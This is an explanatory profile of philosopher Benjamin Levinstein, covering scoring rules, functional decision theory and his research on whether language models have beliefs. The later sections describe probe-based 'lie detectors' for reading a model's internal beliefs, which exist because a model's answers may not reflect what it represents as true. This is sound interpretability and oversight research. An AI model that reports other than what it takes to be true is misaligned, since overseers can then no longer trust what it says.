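# Benjamin Levinstein: from formal epistemology to the philosophy of AI

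## Who is Benjamin Levinstein, and how did he come to work on AI?

Benjamin Levinstein is a philosopher who studies rational belief and rational choice. He spent most of a decade at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign and now works at Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models. His early papers are about how to measure the accuracy of a person's degrees of belief. His later work, mostly co-authored, examines a theory of choice for agents whose decisions others can predict, whether language models have beliefs, and when it is rational to hand a decision to an AI system.

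In March 2026, the philosopher Brian Leiter reported the move in *Levinstein from Illinois/Urbana to Anthropic (!)*, a post on Leiter Reports, his blog about the profession. Leiter wrote that Levinstein, by then a tenured associate professor, had been on leave at Anthropic and would leave Illinois in the fall to continue there. Levinstein's profile on PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers, also lists Anthropic as his affiliation. Neither page gives a job title, and what he does at the company does not appear to be public.

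Leiter wondered whether any tenured philosopher had left for an AI company before. One reader pointed to Lisa Miracchi Titus, who left a tenured post at the University of Denver to work at Meta, so Levinstein was probably not the first. Mohammad, Detrow and Yu (2026) reported in *Why AI companies are hiring philosophers to help develop their models* that, by July, a growing number of AI labs were recruiting philosophers.

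### Degrees of belief and how to score them

Levinstein earned his undergraduate degree in philosophy, with a minor in mathematics, from the University of Chicago in 2007, and his doctorate from Rutgers in 2013. These dates, and most of those below, come from his *Curriculum Vitæ* (2023). From 2013 to 2015 he was a postdoctoral researcher at the University of Bristol, working on the project "Epistemic Utility Theory: Foundations and Applications". The project was in formal epistemology, which uses probability and decision theory to study belief and knowledge. Nearly everything he has since written about AI uses the same tools.

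A credence is a degree of belief in a claim, given as a number from 0 to 1. Someone with credence 0.7 in rain is fairly confident that it will rain, and if she is coherent, she has credence 0.3 in no rain. A utility is a number for how good an outcome is to her. Suppose taking an umbrella is worth 8 to her if it rains and 6 if it stays dry, while leaving it at home is worth 0 if it rains and 10 if it stays dry. The expected utility of each option is the average of its utilities, weighted by her credences. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 6 = 7.4, and leaving it has an expected utility of 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 10 = 3. On the standard view, she should take the umbrella because it has the higher expected utility.

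All this takes the credence as given, but credences can also be better or worse. A scoring rule measures how bad a credence is by assigning a penalty that depends on the credence and on what turns out to be true. The best known is the Brier score, which in its simplest form is the square of the credence's distance from the truth. A forecaster who reports a credence of x in rain gets a penalty of (1 − x)² if it rains and x² if it does not.

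If the same person, whose credence in rain is 0.7, reports 0.7, she expects a penalty of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If she rounds up and reports 1, the penalty is 0 when it rains and 1 when it doesn't, so she expects 0.30. Honest reporting gives her the lower expected penalty, and this holds for any credence. With credence p, the expected penalty for reporting x is (x − p)² + p(1 − p). Only the first term depends on the report, and it is zero exactly when x = p.

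A rule with this property is called strictly proper, meaning that a forecaster expects the lowest penalty only when she reports her actual credence. Many natural-looking rules are not strictly proper. For example, if the penalty is the distance from the truth rather than its square, a forecaster with credence 0.7 expects a penalty of 0.42 if she reports honestly and 0.30 if she reports 1, so she has an incentive to exaggerate.

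Levinstein is a proponent of accuracy-first epistemology, the view that closeness to the truth ultimately makes degrees of belief rational. Its defenders try to derive the norms of rational belief, such as obeying the laws of probability, from the aim of accuracy alone. Their derivations depend heavily on which scoring rule they use to measure accuracy, and in much of his early work Levinstein asks what could justify that choice.

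His answer in "A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility" (2017) was based on practical decisions. He used a theorem of the statistician Mark Schervish to argue that a practically rational agent will measure the expected loss from her credences with a strictly proper rule, and that the right rule for her depends on the decisions she expects to face. Suppose, for example, that tickets paying 1 if it rains are sold at every price t between 0 and 1, and an agent buys each ticket that costs less than her credence x in rain. If it rains, she has missed a gain of 1 − t on every ticket she declined, and these losses add up to (1 − x)²/2 across all the prices. If it stays dry, she has lost t on every ticket she bought, which adds up to x²/2. In either case, her loss is half the Brier penalty. The Brier score therefore suits someone who expects to face choices equally at every level of risk, while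 someone whose choices mostly depend on the difference between 0.95 and 0.99 needs a rule that penalizes errors in that range more heavily.

That makes the Brier score one option among many, and Levinstein had already rejected it as a pure measure of inaccuracy. The philosophers Hannes Leitgeb and Richard Pettigrew had argued that agents should minimize expected inaccuracy as measured by the Brier score. In some cases where new evidence makes a claim more probable but not certain, this leads to an unusual way of revising other credences. Jeffrey conditionalization, the orthodox method, multiplies the credence in each possibility compatible with the claim by the same factor, whereas Leitgeb and Pettigrew's method adds the same amount to each. Suppose a noise in the attic has two possible sources, an animal at 0.30 and something outlandish at 0.01, and evidence raises the total for "there was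 a noise" from 0.31 to 0.61. Multiplying leaves the outlandish source at about 0.02, while adding equally raises it to 0.16. In a 2012 paper, written as a graduate student, Levinstein called Leitgeb and Pettigrew's method irrational and concluded that the Brier score and its quadratic relatives should be abandoned.

Levinstein favours accuracy-first epistemology, but he has also raised a problem for it. Some claims matter more than others, and how much a claim matters can depend on how the world is. In 2019 he argued that epistemic utility theory has no standard way to accommodate this kind of importance. In the simplest case, suppose that errors about a claim count three times as much if it is true as if it is false. An agent with credence 0.7 who weights the Brier score accordingly will expect to do best by reporting 0.875 instead of 0.7, so the weighted rule is no longer proper. With Jason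 Konek, a colleague from Bristol, Levinstein has defended the foundations of the accuracy-first approach in *Mind*, and by 2023 the two had a book on it under contract with Cambridge University Press.

### From existential risk to machine learning

Levinstein's interest in AI first appears in a short biography from about the time he left Bristol, on the website of IEA-USP, the institute for advanced study at the University of São Paulo. It lists existential risk, "especially related to AI", among his current interests, along with population ethics and Bayesian epistemology. In 2015 he became a James Martin Research Fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied threats to humanity's long-term survival until it closed in 2024. In 2016 he tutored at Oxford on the ethics and epistemology of existential risk, and gave a talk called "Logical Decision Theory and Its Consequences"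 at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge.

Logical decision theory is a family of ideas that AI safety researchers had been developing outside academic philosophy. One of these researchers was Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley nonprofit that works on the dangers of highly capable AI. He and Levinstein wrote "Cheating Death in Damascus", which sets out functional decision theory. Levinstein presented the paper at philosophy departments and at the Formal Epistemology Workshop in 2017, and *The Journal of Philosophy* published it in 2020.

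After another postdoctoral year at Rutgers, he joined Illinois as an assistant professor in 2017. There he taught logic, theory of knowledge, introductory philosophy, and a graduate seminar on decision theory. He sat on the scientific committee of a conference on AI, ethics and society in 2017, but no paper on his April 2023 CV has AI or machine learning in its title. So for some years he thought about AI and occasionally spoke on it, while making his name in epistemology and decision theory.

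The Andrew W. Mellon Foundation gave Levinstein the money and time to change direction through a New Directions Fellowship, which lets humanities scholars train in a discipline outside their own. Sources differ slightly on the dates. Levinstein gives the fellowship as $256,000 for 2019–2022. The Mellon Foundation's *University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign* (2020) lists a fellowship grant of $257,000 over 26 months, dated March 5, 2020. The entry doesn't name the recipient, but the grant is almost certainly the same award. The University of Illinois (2020) congratulated him that September on a fellowship for the academic year 2020–21, and the University of Illinois (2022) described it as a multi-year grant, awarded in 2020, to study AI and how it makes decisions. Perhaps Levinstein counts from 2019 because he applied then.

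Levinstein told a writer for the university what he wanted from it. The resulting article, Winans (2022), *Studying the decisions of artificial intelligence*, is the fullest public account of his reasons. He said that a person making a decision can be thought of as running a procedure, much as a computer does. The difference is that people often cannot say why the computer decided as it did. They rely on it with what he called "justified faith", and when it goes wrong they may be unable to explain why.

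His example was COMPAS, a program that some American courts use to estimate how likely an offender is to reoffend. A 2016 report found that it systematically rated Black Americans as more likely to reoffend than similar white Americans. The program did not use race as an input, but it did use facts that correlate with race, such as whether a defendant's parents had been in jail. Levinstein wrote in his grant proposal that whether an algorithm is unfair is partly an ethical question, but also depends on "the nuts and bolts of the algorithm" and of its data. A philosopher who knows only the ethics will therefore miss part of the answer. This seems right, though the example concerns which inputs a program uses, and an outsider can check that without knowing much computer science. The case for learning how the algorithms work is stronger for large neural networks, because a list of their inputs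 doesn't explain why they produce a particular output.

Levinstein planned to study with computer scientists at Illinois and to visit a lab at Carnegie Mellon that works on cooperative AI. He told Winans that computer scientists were "literally teaching computers how to learn", which gave epistemologists a reason to pay attention because it put their subject into practice.

Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk, also gave him $58,000 for 2022–2023 to develop a course. This was presumably "Computation and Humanity's Future", which the University of Illinois mentions in an undated department profile. The profile also lists the regranting programme of the FTX cryptocurrency exchange's philanthropic fund as a funder. That fund collapsed with the exchange in November 2022, and his CV from April 2023 lists no grant from it. By the time of the profile, his interests had begun to shift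 to the alignment problem, which is how to make sure that advanced AI systems act in keeping with human values and goals. According to the profile, humanity is likely to lose control over its own future decisions if this fails. The profile also describes him as a supporter of functional decision theory, though only "on some days".

Levinstein put what he had learned about how transformers work into *A Conceptual Guide to Transformers*, which he published in parts on his Substack newsletter in 2023. Transformers are the kind of neural network behind nearly all large language models. They take in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and training adjusts them to predict the next one. The first three parts of the guide cover a transformer's components. The fourth addresses what Levinstein regards as a conceptual mistake, the idea that all a language model is trying to do is predict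 the next token.

Levinstein gave two reasons why, even if a model does try to do something, it is wrong to think that it aims to predict well. First, after a chatbot like ChatGPT is trained on prediction, developers fine-tune it on people's ratings of its answers. It has then had two quite different kinds of feedback, and it is unclear what the mixture would lead it to aim at. Second, even when a model is trained only on prediction, training finds *some* algorithm that predicts well on text like the training text. It doesn't follow that the algorithm aims to predict well.

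Here he used an analogy with evolution. Natural selection favours organisms that pass on their genes, but it would be odd to say that his dog is trying to maximize her genetic fitness when she scratches her ear. Humans who use birth control or collect baseball cards are even harder to describe that way.

The argument that we cannot infer a system's goals from the process that produced it is convincing. It gives no reason to think that a language model has goals or beliefs of its own. Levinstein acknowledged how little anyone knew about what goes on inside these systems, which he described as "gigantic inscrutable matrices" that somehow produce sensible text. But if the argument works, it removes a popular reason for being sure that they have no goals or beliefs. In a footnote, he accused the computer scientist Murray Shanahan of a sophisticated version of the same mistake, for arguing that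 language models only find likely continuations of a text and have no concepts of truth and falsity.

In the same instalment, Levinstein made some guesses about progress. He noted that the error in predicting text falls smoothly as models grow, but that nobody could say in advance which skills would emerge along the way. He was impatient with professors who listed things ChatGPT could not do, such as passing a college exam or solving mildly complex mathematics problems, because the next model might manage them with more layers and computing power but no new idea. Models can now do all of this, though new training methods contributed as well as size. He also saw a possible bottleneck. Each token attends to every earlier one, so doubling the length of the input roughly quadruples the computation, and large models of the time were typically trained on inputs of 1,024 or 2,048 tokens. He guessed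 that engineers would find ways around this, and said he wouldn't bet on scaling being held up. Developers have since gone far past those lengths.

His first research paper on language models, *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, followed in July 2023. He wrote it with Daniel Herrmann, a decision theorist and philosopher of AI who was then at the University of California, Irvine, and is now an assistant professor at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill. They tested two methods for reading a model's beliefs from its internal workings and found that both failed to generalize. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), they set out conditions that something inside a model must meet to count as a belief, and compared identifying beliefs in a model with the way decision theorists measure belief in people. Levinstein returned to his older interest in how accuracy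 bears on decisions in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025), which is about when to delegate to an AI whose values differ from one's own.

The acknowledgements of the first paper show how far Levinstein had moved from his early work. He and Herrmann ran their experiments on a computing cluster belonging to the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and they thanked Murray Shanahan, among others, for comments. Levinstein credited the Mellon fellowship and Open Philanthropy for support.

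## What did he and Nate Soares argue about rational choice?

Whether someone takes an umbrella has no bearing on whether it rains, so she can use the same credence in rain to evaluate taking it and leaving it. Choices are harder when they are evidence about something they cannot affect. Philosophers have two main theories for such cases. A follower of evidential decision theory (EDT) chooses the act that would be the best news about how things will turn out, while a follower of causal decision theory (CDT) chooses the act she expects to cause the best results.

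EDT and CDT recommend different choices in Newcomb's problem. A transparent box contains $1,000, and an opaque box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. An agent may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already put the million in the opaque box if and only if she expected the agent to take only that box. A follower of EDT takes only the opaque box, because doing so is strong evidence that the million is in it. A follower of CDT takes both, because the choice can't change what is in the opaque box, and the transparent box adds $1,000 either way. Philosophers have disagreed since 1969 about which choice is rational.

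In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares (2020) looked instead for cases in which they thought each theory plainly goes wrong. They then proposed a third theory, functional decision theory (FDT), to handle both kinds of case. In the conference version of the paper, Soares and Levinstein (2017) called FDT a generalization of Wei Dai's "updateless" decision theory and a successor to the "timeless" decision theory of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded Soares's institute. They also credited several academic philosophers with similar ideas.

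### Death in Damascus

You are in Damascus when Death tells you that he is coming for you tomorrow. You can stay, or you can pay $1 to flee to Aleppo. You value your life at $1,000, and you will die if you and Death are in the same city. Death chose his city yesterday and cannot change it, but he perfectly predicts what you will do.

Let q be your credence that Death will be in Damascus. Your choice now can't change where he will be, so under CDT you use q to value both options. Staying is worth 1000(1 − q) and fleeing is worth 1000q − 1. If q is 0.9, staying is worth 100 and fleeing 899, so you should flee. But as you become sure that you will flee, you become sure that Death has gone to Aleppo. Once q has fallen to 0.1, staying is worth 900 and fleeing 99, so you should stay. Becoming sure that you will stay then raises q again, and fleeing becomes the better option.

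The philosopher James Joyce, a defender of CDT, answers that you should keep revising your credences until the two options look equally good, which happens when q is 0.5005. You may then choose either, even though going to Aleppo costs a dollar. By your own calculation each option is worth $499.50 at that point, although you know that you will die whichever you pick.

A variant by Arif Ahmed makes this look worse. Fleeing is now free, and a stranger offers to sell you, for $1, a coin whose toss Death cannot predict. If you let the coin decide where you go, you have a 50% chance of survival, and without it you are certain to die. But under CDT, the values of staying and fleeing add up to 1,000, so at least one is always worth 500 or more. The coin is worth 499, so according to CDT you should turn it down. Levinstein and Soares doubted that even committed defenders of CDT would do so.

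Some other version of CDT might allow you to buy the coin. So *Cheating Death in Damascus* also contains a new case meant to catch every standard version. You can now stay in Damascus, go to Aleppo for free, or pay $1,001 to climb Mount Olympus. If you die on Olympus, you get to talk with the gods, which is worth $1,501 to you. The payoffs are:

| | Death in Aleppo | Death in Damascus | Death on Olympus |
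|---|---|---|---|
| Go to Aleppo | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Stay in Damascus | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Climb Olympus | −1 | −1 | 500 |

Wherever Death is, climbing gives a worse outcome than either alternative, so both alternatives causally dominate it and no standard causal decision theorist can recommend it. But Death will be wherever you go, so the only outcomes that can happen are 0, 0 and 500, and the climber gets the 500.

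This is the paper's best argument against CDT because it doesn't depend on any account of how people deliberate. A causal decision theorist can still reply that someone who dies in Aleppo would have lived had he stayed in Damascus. That is true on a causal reading, but it is little help to someone who knew beforehand that he would die whichever city he chose.

### The blackmail letter

A follower of EDT handles the Death cases without trouble. She stays in Damascus, buys the coin when someone offers it, and climbs Olympus. Levinstein and Soares rejected EDT because of a different case, which Soares had devised with Benya Fallenstein.

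An agent has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and drafts a letter asking her for $1,000. He sends it only if exactly one of two things holds: she has termites, or she will pay on receiving the letter. She receives it.

If she pays, she loses $1,000 but can infer that she has no termites. If she refuses, she can infer that she has termites and so has lost $1,000,000. Paying is much better news, so a follower of EDT pays, even though paying has no effect on whether she has termites.

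Suppose there is a 1% chance of termites. Someone disposed to pay gets the letter, and loses $1,000, only if she doesn't have termites. Her expected loss is 0.01 × $1,000,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $10,990. Someone disposed to refuse loses money only if she has termites, so her expected loss is $10,000. The equations in the paper would put the payer's loss at $11,000, because they include the $1,000 payment even when she has termites and no letter would come. Refusing has the lower expected loss on either calculation.

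### Choosing the output of a procedure

In FDT, an agent thinks of herself as running a decision procedure that takes in her beliefs, aims and situation and returns an act. The same procedure can run in more than one place. If Death predicts her act by working through her reasoning, he has run the procedure too, and both runs must give the same output for the same input. Levinstein and Soares call this kind of link subjunctive dependence. It is not causal, just as two calculators multiplying 17 by 23 will show the same number without either affecting the other. It also has no direction in time, so a prediction made before the agent's birth can depend on what she decides today.

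All three theories rank an act *a* by its expected utility, but they differ in the probability they give to each possible state of the world *s*:

- EDT uses P(*s* | *a*), the probability of the state given that she does *a*.
- CDT uses P(*s* | do(act = *a*)). She imagines setting her act to *a*, and changes only what the act would cause.
- FDT uses P(*s* | do(procedure = *a*)). She imagines setting the output of her procedure to *a*, and changes everything that depends on that output, including other people's predictions of it.

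In Damascus, a follower of FDT reasons that if her procedure returned "flee", Death would be in Aleppo, so she would die either way and fleeing would also cost her a dollar. She stays, and her reasons don't change as she becomes sure that she will. On the same reasoning, she climbs Olympus. When the letter comes, she reasons that her policy on paying affects whether she gets such letters but not whether she has termites, so she refuses to pay. Of the three theories, only FDT supports all of these choices. In Newcomb's problem, she takes one box.

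A prediction can be accurate without depending on the agent's reasoning. Suppose that 99% of blue-eyed people take both boxes, and that the predictor looks only at eye colour. A blue-eyed follower of FDT who knows this takes both boxes, because her reasoning doesn't affect the prediction. Death, however, need not simulate the agent for his prediction to depend on her decision procedure. Levinstein and Soares allow him to look up her location in a reliable appointment book, and hold that the entry depends on her procedure. This stretches the notion of dependence, since it is easy to see why a second run of her procedure must match the first, but much less clear why an entry in a book must.

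### What critics have said

Levinstein and Soares admitted that the largest gap in their theory is that nobody has a full account of what would be true if a function returned a different output for the same input. A function's output for a given input is a mathematical fact, so if the agent's procedure in fact returns "stay", supposing that it returns "flee" is like supposing that 7 is even.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz pressed this point in a referee's report that he later published as *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018). He was criticizing a paper by Yudkowsky and Soares that Levinstein did not co-write, but Levinstein's paper with Soares uses the same kind of supposition, so the objection applies to both. When mathematicians assume something false, as in a proof by contradiction, they accept whatever follows from it, and everything follows from it. By that standard, if FDT recommended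 taking both boxes, the opaque box would be empty and would also contain a million dollars. The agent's credences would also be incoherent, because she would remain certain of basic arithmetic, which rules out what she is supposing.

Kocurek addresses both papers in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*. He is a causal decision theorist, but he thinks the problem is solvable. Most people do not know which function describes their decision-making. When such a person asks what would happen if her procedure returned "flee", by "her procedure" she can mean whichever one she would then be using. She might easily have used a different one, so she is not supposing anything impossible.

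The difficulty returns for an agent that is certain which function it runs and would stay certain under any supposition. An AI system with access to its own source code might be like this, and Kocurek notes that the original motivation for FDT was to guide artificial agents. For agents with this certainty, he suggests treating the impossible supposition as a change in what the agent's terms mean, which lets the probabilities stay coherent. He grants that this is not yet a complete theory.

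Kocurek's first point seems to save FDT for most human decisions, but it leaves open how similar two procedures must be before a change in one counts as a change in the other. That matters because a real predictor would at best approximate the person she predicts.

Schwarz also disputed the claim that followers of FDT do better. Suppose you have a secret that would ruin you, and a blackmailer asks for a single payment of $1 to keep it. A follower of FDT refuses, because blackmailers tend to avoid people who refuse. Schwarz called this advice insane, because the blackmailer has already made the demand, and among people in that position, those who pay do far better. FDT's followers do better overall only if we also count how rarely they are blackmailed. Schwarz conceded that an engineer designing an agent might well count that, but he denied that it makes refusing rational.

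One reader replied to the post that if the blackmailer predicts perfectly, a person who would refuse never meets him, so the bad outcome cannot happen. If he predicts almost perfectly, it happens so rarely that refusing is still better on average. Schwarz answered that he had meant an imperfect predictor. He agreed that selfish followers of FDT often do better on average, but he preferred to judge theories by their results across many decision problems, regardless of how people came to face them. He admitted that he could not prove his test was the right one.

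Others have argued over the same test without aiming at Levinstein's paper. In *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, Wells distinguishes doing well because of one's opportunities from doing well because of one's decisions. He is arguing against the claim that EDT must be right because its followers end up rich in Newcomb's problem. In *Success-First Decision Theories* (2018), Preston Greene agrees that this success doesn't vindicate EDT, but his reason is that it doesn't generalize to other problems. A theory whose followers succeed more widely could still be vindicated this way, and Greene thinks well of FDT in this respect.

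One case in *Cheating Death in Damascus* makes it hard to rely much on success alone. You are deciding whether to shoot a despot. A fifth of people have a brain lesion that makes them more willing to shoot and makes them miss. Hitting him is worth 10, missing −30, and not shooting 0. With the original figures, two-thirds of those who shoot have the lesion, so shooters do badly on average.

Levinstein and Soares argued that the case needs more detail, and that if the detail is filled in one natural way, a follower of FDT should shoot. Her decision cannot give her the lesion, so she uses the 20% base rate, and the expected value of shooting is 0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10 = 2. If shooters still do worse on average, they wrote, that is because of factors outside FDT's control. This may be right, but a causal decision theorist says much the same about the empty box in Newcomb's problem. Each side discounts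 some of its followers' losses as bad luck. They disagree about which facts a decision controls, and counting winnings can't settle that.

### Free riders, ostriches and self-knowledge

Levinstein soon applied the open question about similar procedures to ethics in *Act Consequentialism Without Free Rides* (2020), written with Greene. Act consequentialists judge an act by its consequences. Molly, a voter, thinks Stephen would make a better president than Leopold, but her vote will almost certainly change nothing, so on this view she may stay at home. Many people would want to ask her what would happen if everyone stayed at home.

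Rule consequentialists try to accommodate the question by judging rules instead of acts. Brad Hooker, for instance, looks for the rules that would do the most good if about 90% of each new generation internalized them. Greene and Levinstein objected that the 90% figure is arbitrary, and that Molly isn't wondering what to teach the next generation. They proposed to keep judging acts but calculate expected consequences with FDT. Molly then considers what would happen if everyone who reasons as she does voted.

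Evidential decision theory would support voting less reliably. If Molly were certain that people like her would vote, she would learn nothing new about them from her own vote, so she could stay at home. Functional decision theory also doesn't require everybody to act alike. In another example, Umberto is deciding whether to have children, and believes there will be a catastrophe if more than a third of the people who reason like him do so. Under the theory, he should have children only if his desire for them is among the strongest third in that group.

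Greene and Levinstein let the ethicist choose how alike two reasoners must be, to fit her moral convictions. They regarded this flexibility as a virtue, since "what if everyone did that?" is itself vague about who counts as everyone. That is a fair reason to let the required similarity vary, but it doesn't help the ethicist choose a level, and a freely chosen level looks about as arbitrary as Hooker's 90%.

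In a footnote, the two called FDT the most complete and compelling theory of its type so far. Levinstein has since been more guarded. A couple of years later, his University of Illinois profile described him as a proponent of FDT only "on some days", and he does not argue for it in his two 2024 papers with Yoaav Isaacs, a philosopher at Baylor University.

The first, *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (Isaacs and Levinstein 2024), returns to what is wrong with EDT. David Lewis had complained in 1981 that EDT "commends the ostrich as rational", because its followers act to get good news. Isaacs and Levinstein agreed, but they thought Newcomb's problem was poor evidence for the charge, since a follower of FDT also takes one box and is not managing the news, so they offered a new case.

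John's kidnappers toss a fair coin in secret. They will free him if it lands heads and torture him if it lands tails. A light flashes in each of two rounds. Red suggests tails and green suggests heads, and the colour is 90% reliable. Whenever John sees red, he may pay $1 to make sure any later flash is red too. The kidnappers then erase his memory, and he is certain he would choose the same way each time.

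John sees red. If he is someone who doesn't pay, his credence that the kidnappers will torture him is 0.9. If he is someone who pays, this might be the second round, in which case he has already rigged the light, so red is weaker evidence. In a version that avoids some disputes about how to update on such evidence, a payer's credence is about 0.867. A follower of EDT who cares much more about torture than about a dollar therefore pays. Paying does not help him, because the kidnappers torture payers exactly as often as everyone else. Followers of CDT and FDT both keep the dollar. This seems a cleaner case than the termite letter because John only has to know how he would behave, and no uncanny predictor is needed.

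The second paper, Isaacs and Levinstein's *Decision Theory Without Luminosity*, is about people who are unsure of their own credences. In their example, Jane has credence 0.5 in rain but is only 50% sure that this is her credence. Someone offers her a bet that pays $2 if her credence in rain is *not* 0.5 and costs her $1 if it is. Given her uncertainty, the bet's expected value is 0.5 × $2 − 0.5 × $1 = $0.50, so she should take it. But because her credence is in fact 0.5, she is certain to lose $1.

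Their remedy is a "self-confident" decision theory, on which Jane should choose using the credences she would have if she knew her actual credences, utilities and options. The remedy works for both CDT and EDT, and Isaacs and Levinstein do not choose between them. An obvious objection is that Jane cannot follow advice based on facts she doesn't know. To win a nickel, a self-confident agent would bet her life that her credences are what they in fact are, and she might do so expecting to die. Isaacs and Levinstein reply that ordinary decision theory has the same defect, because someone who is confident of rain without realizing it cannot see why she should bet on rain either. The reply has some force, but being convinced that a bet will kill you is surely worse than being unable to see why it is good.

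They also argue that if you were building a robot that could never be certain of its own credences, you would give it a self-confident decision rule, because the robot would then win more of its bets. They infer that such a rule would be good for people too. When Schwarz considered FDT, he had refused to infer what it is rational to do from what an engineer would build.

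## Does he think language models have beliefs, and can we read them?

Decision theory assumes that an agent has credences and utilities, but it is in doubt whether a language model has either. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (*Philosophical Studies*, 2024), Levinstein and Herrmann called the question of whether models have beliefs largely empirical and did not take a side. Their own experiments suggested that nobody yet knew how to answer it.

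### Parrots and investors

In 2021, the linguist Emily Bender and her colleagues called a language model a "stochastic parrot", a system that strings words together by probability without reference to meaning. Murray Shanahan allowed that a model might contain knowledge, but only as an encyclopedia does. Levinstein also criticized Shanahan's argument from next-word prediction in his guide to transformers.

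Levinstein and Herrmann answered that these arguments rest on a confusion between a system's goal and its means of reaching it. An investor may care only about profit, but she will struggle to make any without beliefs about how firms will perform. Similarly, a model trained only to predict text may predict better if it keeps track of what is true, because much of that text is about the world.

This reply shows only that models could have beliefs, and they claimed no more than that. Philosophers have described environments in which a creature gains nothing by forming beliefs, and predicting text might be like that. The reply also doesn't settle whether a model's predictions depend on anything like a representation of the world.

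Levinstein returned to that question with Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024). They argued that models do represent the world. One of their examples is a model that other researchers trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Those researchers could tell from the model's internal activity whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. But Goldstein and Levinstein found the evidence for beliefs and desires inconclusive. Their biggest worry was that a slight change in the wording of a question can change a model's behaviour, which makes it hard to credit the model with a settled goal or view.

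### Two ways of reading a model

Levinstein and Herrmann thought that asking a model what it believes was not enough, because it may answer in whatever way its training has favoured. They examined probes instead. A probe is a much smaller model used to work out whether the language model takes a statement to be true. As the language model processes a sentence, it represents each token by a long list of numbers, called activations, and revises the list at every layer. A researcher gives it a statement such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya", then feeds the probe only the activations for the last word at a chosen layer, not the text. Researchers use the last word because information only flows forward through the sentence, so only the last word's activations can reflect all of it.

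The computer scientists Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell had trained probes on thousands of statements about topics such as animals, cities and inventions, each labelled true or false. The probes also did well on topics left out of their training, so they seemed to detect truth in general. Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt the method on LLaMA 30b, a model from Meta, and at first got good results too. Then they tested the probes on negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The table gives the share of statements the probes classified correctly.

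| Layer | Scientific facts | Negated facts | Negated facts, after further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 82.6% | 40.8% | 52.6% |
| Fourth-last | 82.1% | 37.3% | 56.8% |
| Eighth-last | 81.0% | 37.3% | 60.1% |

The probes did worse than chance on negated facts. When Levinstein and Herrmann added the original facts and 550 labelled negations about companies to the training data, the probes did only slightly better than chance. Apparently, the probes had learned to detect something that correlates with truth only in sentences without a "not".

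More negations in the training data might fix this failure, but Levinstein and Herrmann saw a more general problem. Researchers can only label statements whose truth is beyond dispute. Such statements also tend to be in textbooks, easy to verify online and widely believed, so a probe could score well by detecting one of those properties instead of truth. That probe would mislead people on contested questions, where they most want to know what a model believes.

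Even an accurate probe might not detect what the model itself believes. If your uncle is always wrong about the stock market, you can make good forecasts by reversing his predictions. But those forecasts are not his beliefs, which will still lead him to buy the wrong stocks.

Contrast-Consistent Search, a method by Collin Burns and colleagues, trains a probe without labels. A researcher pairs each statement with its negation and trains the probe to assign them values *p* and *q* that add up to about 1, as the probabilities of a claim and its negation should. A probe that always answered 0.5 would meet this condition, so the method also penalizes a lack of confidence. The total penalty for a pair is (1 − *p* − *q*)² + min(*p*, *q*)².

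Burns and colleagues had often exceeded 80% accuracy with other models, on longer texts such as film reviews. With LLaMA 30b and short factual sentences, Levinstein and Herrmann's probes got the penalty close to zero but were right only 50–57% of the time, where 50% is the lowest possible score. Most of the probes achieved the low penalty by detecting the word "not" instead of truth. In the last layer, their average outputs added up to about 1, with 0.97 for sentences without a negation and 0.04 for sentences with one.

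The confidence penalty also favors probes that overstate a model's confidence. If a model's credences are 0.6 and 0.4, a probe that outputs them gets a penalty of 0.16, while one that outputs 0.99 and 0.01 gets only 0.0001. The penalty is not a strictly proper scoring rule, so the method can at best reveal what a model believes outright, not how strongly.

Better data would not fix the basic idea either, because many properties besides truth are consistent under negation. Suppose a model has credence 0.9 in a claim and credence 0.7 that the claim is both true and commonly believed. Its credence that the claim is false *or* not commonly believed is then 0.3. Since 0.7 and 0.3 add up to 1, just as 0.9 and 0.1 do, a probe that reads the second pair instead of the first gets no penalty for inconsistency. Such a probe must treat the negated sentence differently from the plain one, but the experiments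 had shown that probes easily tell them apart. The same argument works for any other property in place of common belief.

### Was the model at fault?

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, attributed the failure on negations to the model rather than the probes. They trained four kinds of probe on plain statements and tested them on negated ones, across increasingly capable models. The probes failed on all six topics with Llama-2-7B and succeeded on all six with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Success only required beating chance, but the trend is clear, and LLaMA 30b is older than any model they tested.

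The choice of layer affects how well probes handle negation, too. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on statements like "The city of Paris is in France". The probes got the negated versions almost exactly backwards in the early layers of Llama-3.1-8B, but handled them well in the middle layers. This difference can't explain the 2023 result, because Levinstein and Herrmann only probed late layers.

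So the negation result probably applies more to older models than to current ones. The arguments about labels and about coherence don't depend on it. If Bao and colleagues are right that weaker models have no consistent representation of truth, LLaMA 30b may have had no beliefs of this kind for a probe to find.

### Four criteria for a belief

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein give four criteria for the representations a probe should find: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Each is a matter of degree.

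Accuracy requires the representation to be mostly right about things the model ought to know. Beliefs are worth attributing to a model because they would help to explain its success, and false ones would explain very little. Someone interpreting an unknown language likewise starts by assuming that its speakers are right about simple matters, such as whether it is raining, before turning to harder ones, such as monetary policy. Accuracy is tested on a set of settled facts. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring reasonable beliefs instead of true ones, but it is hard to say which falsehoods are reasonable for a system that has read most of the good text on the internet.

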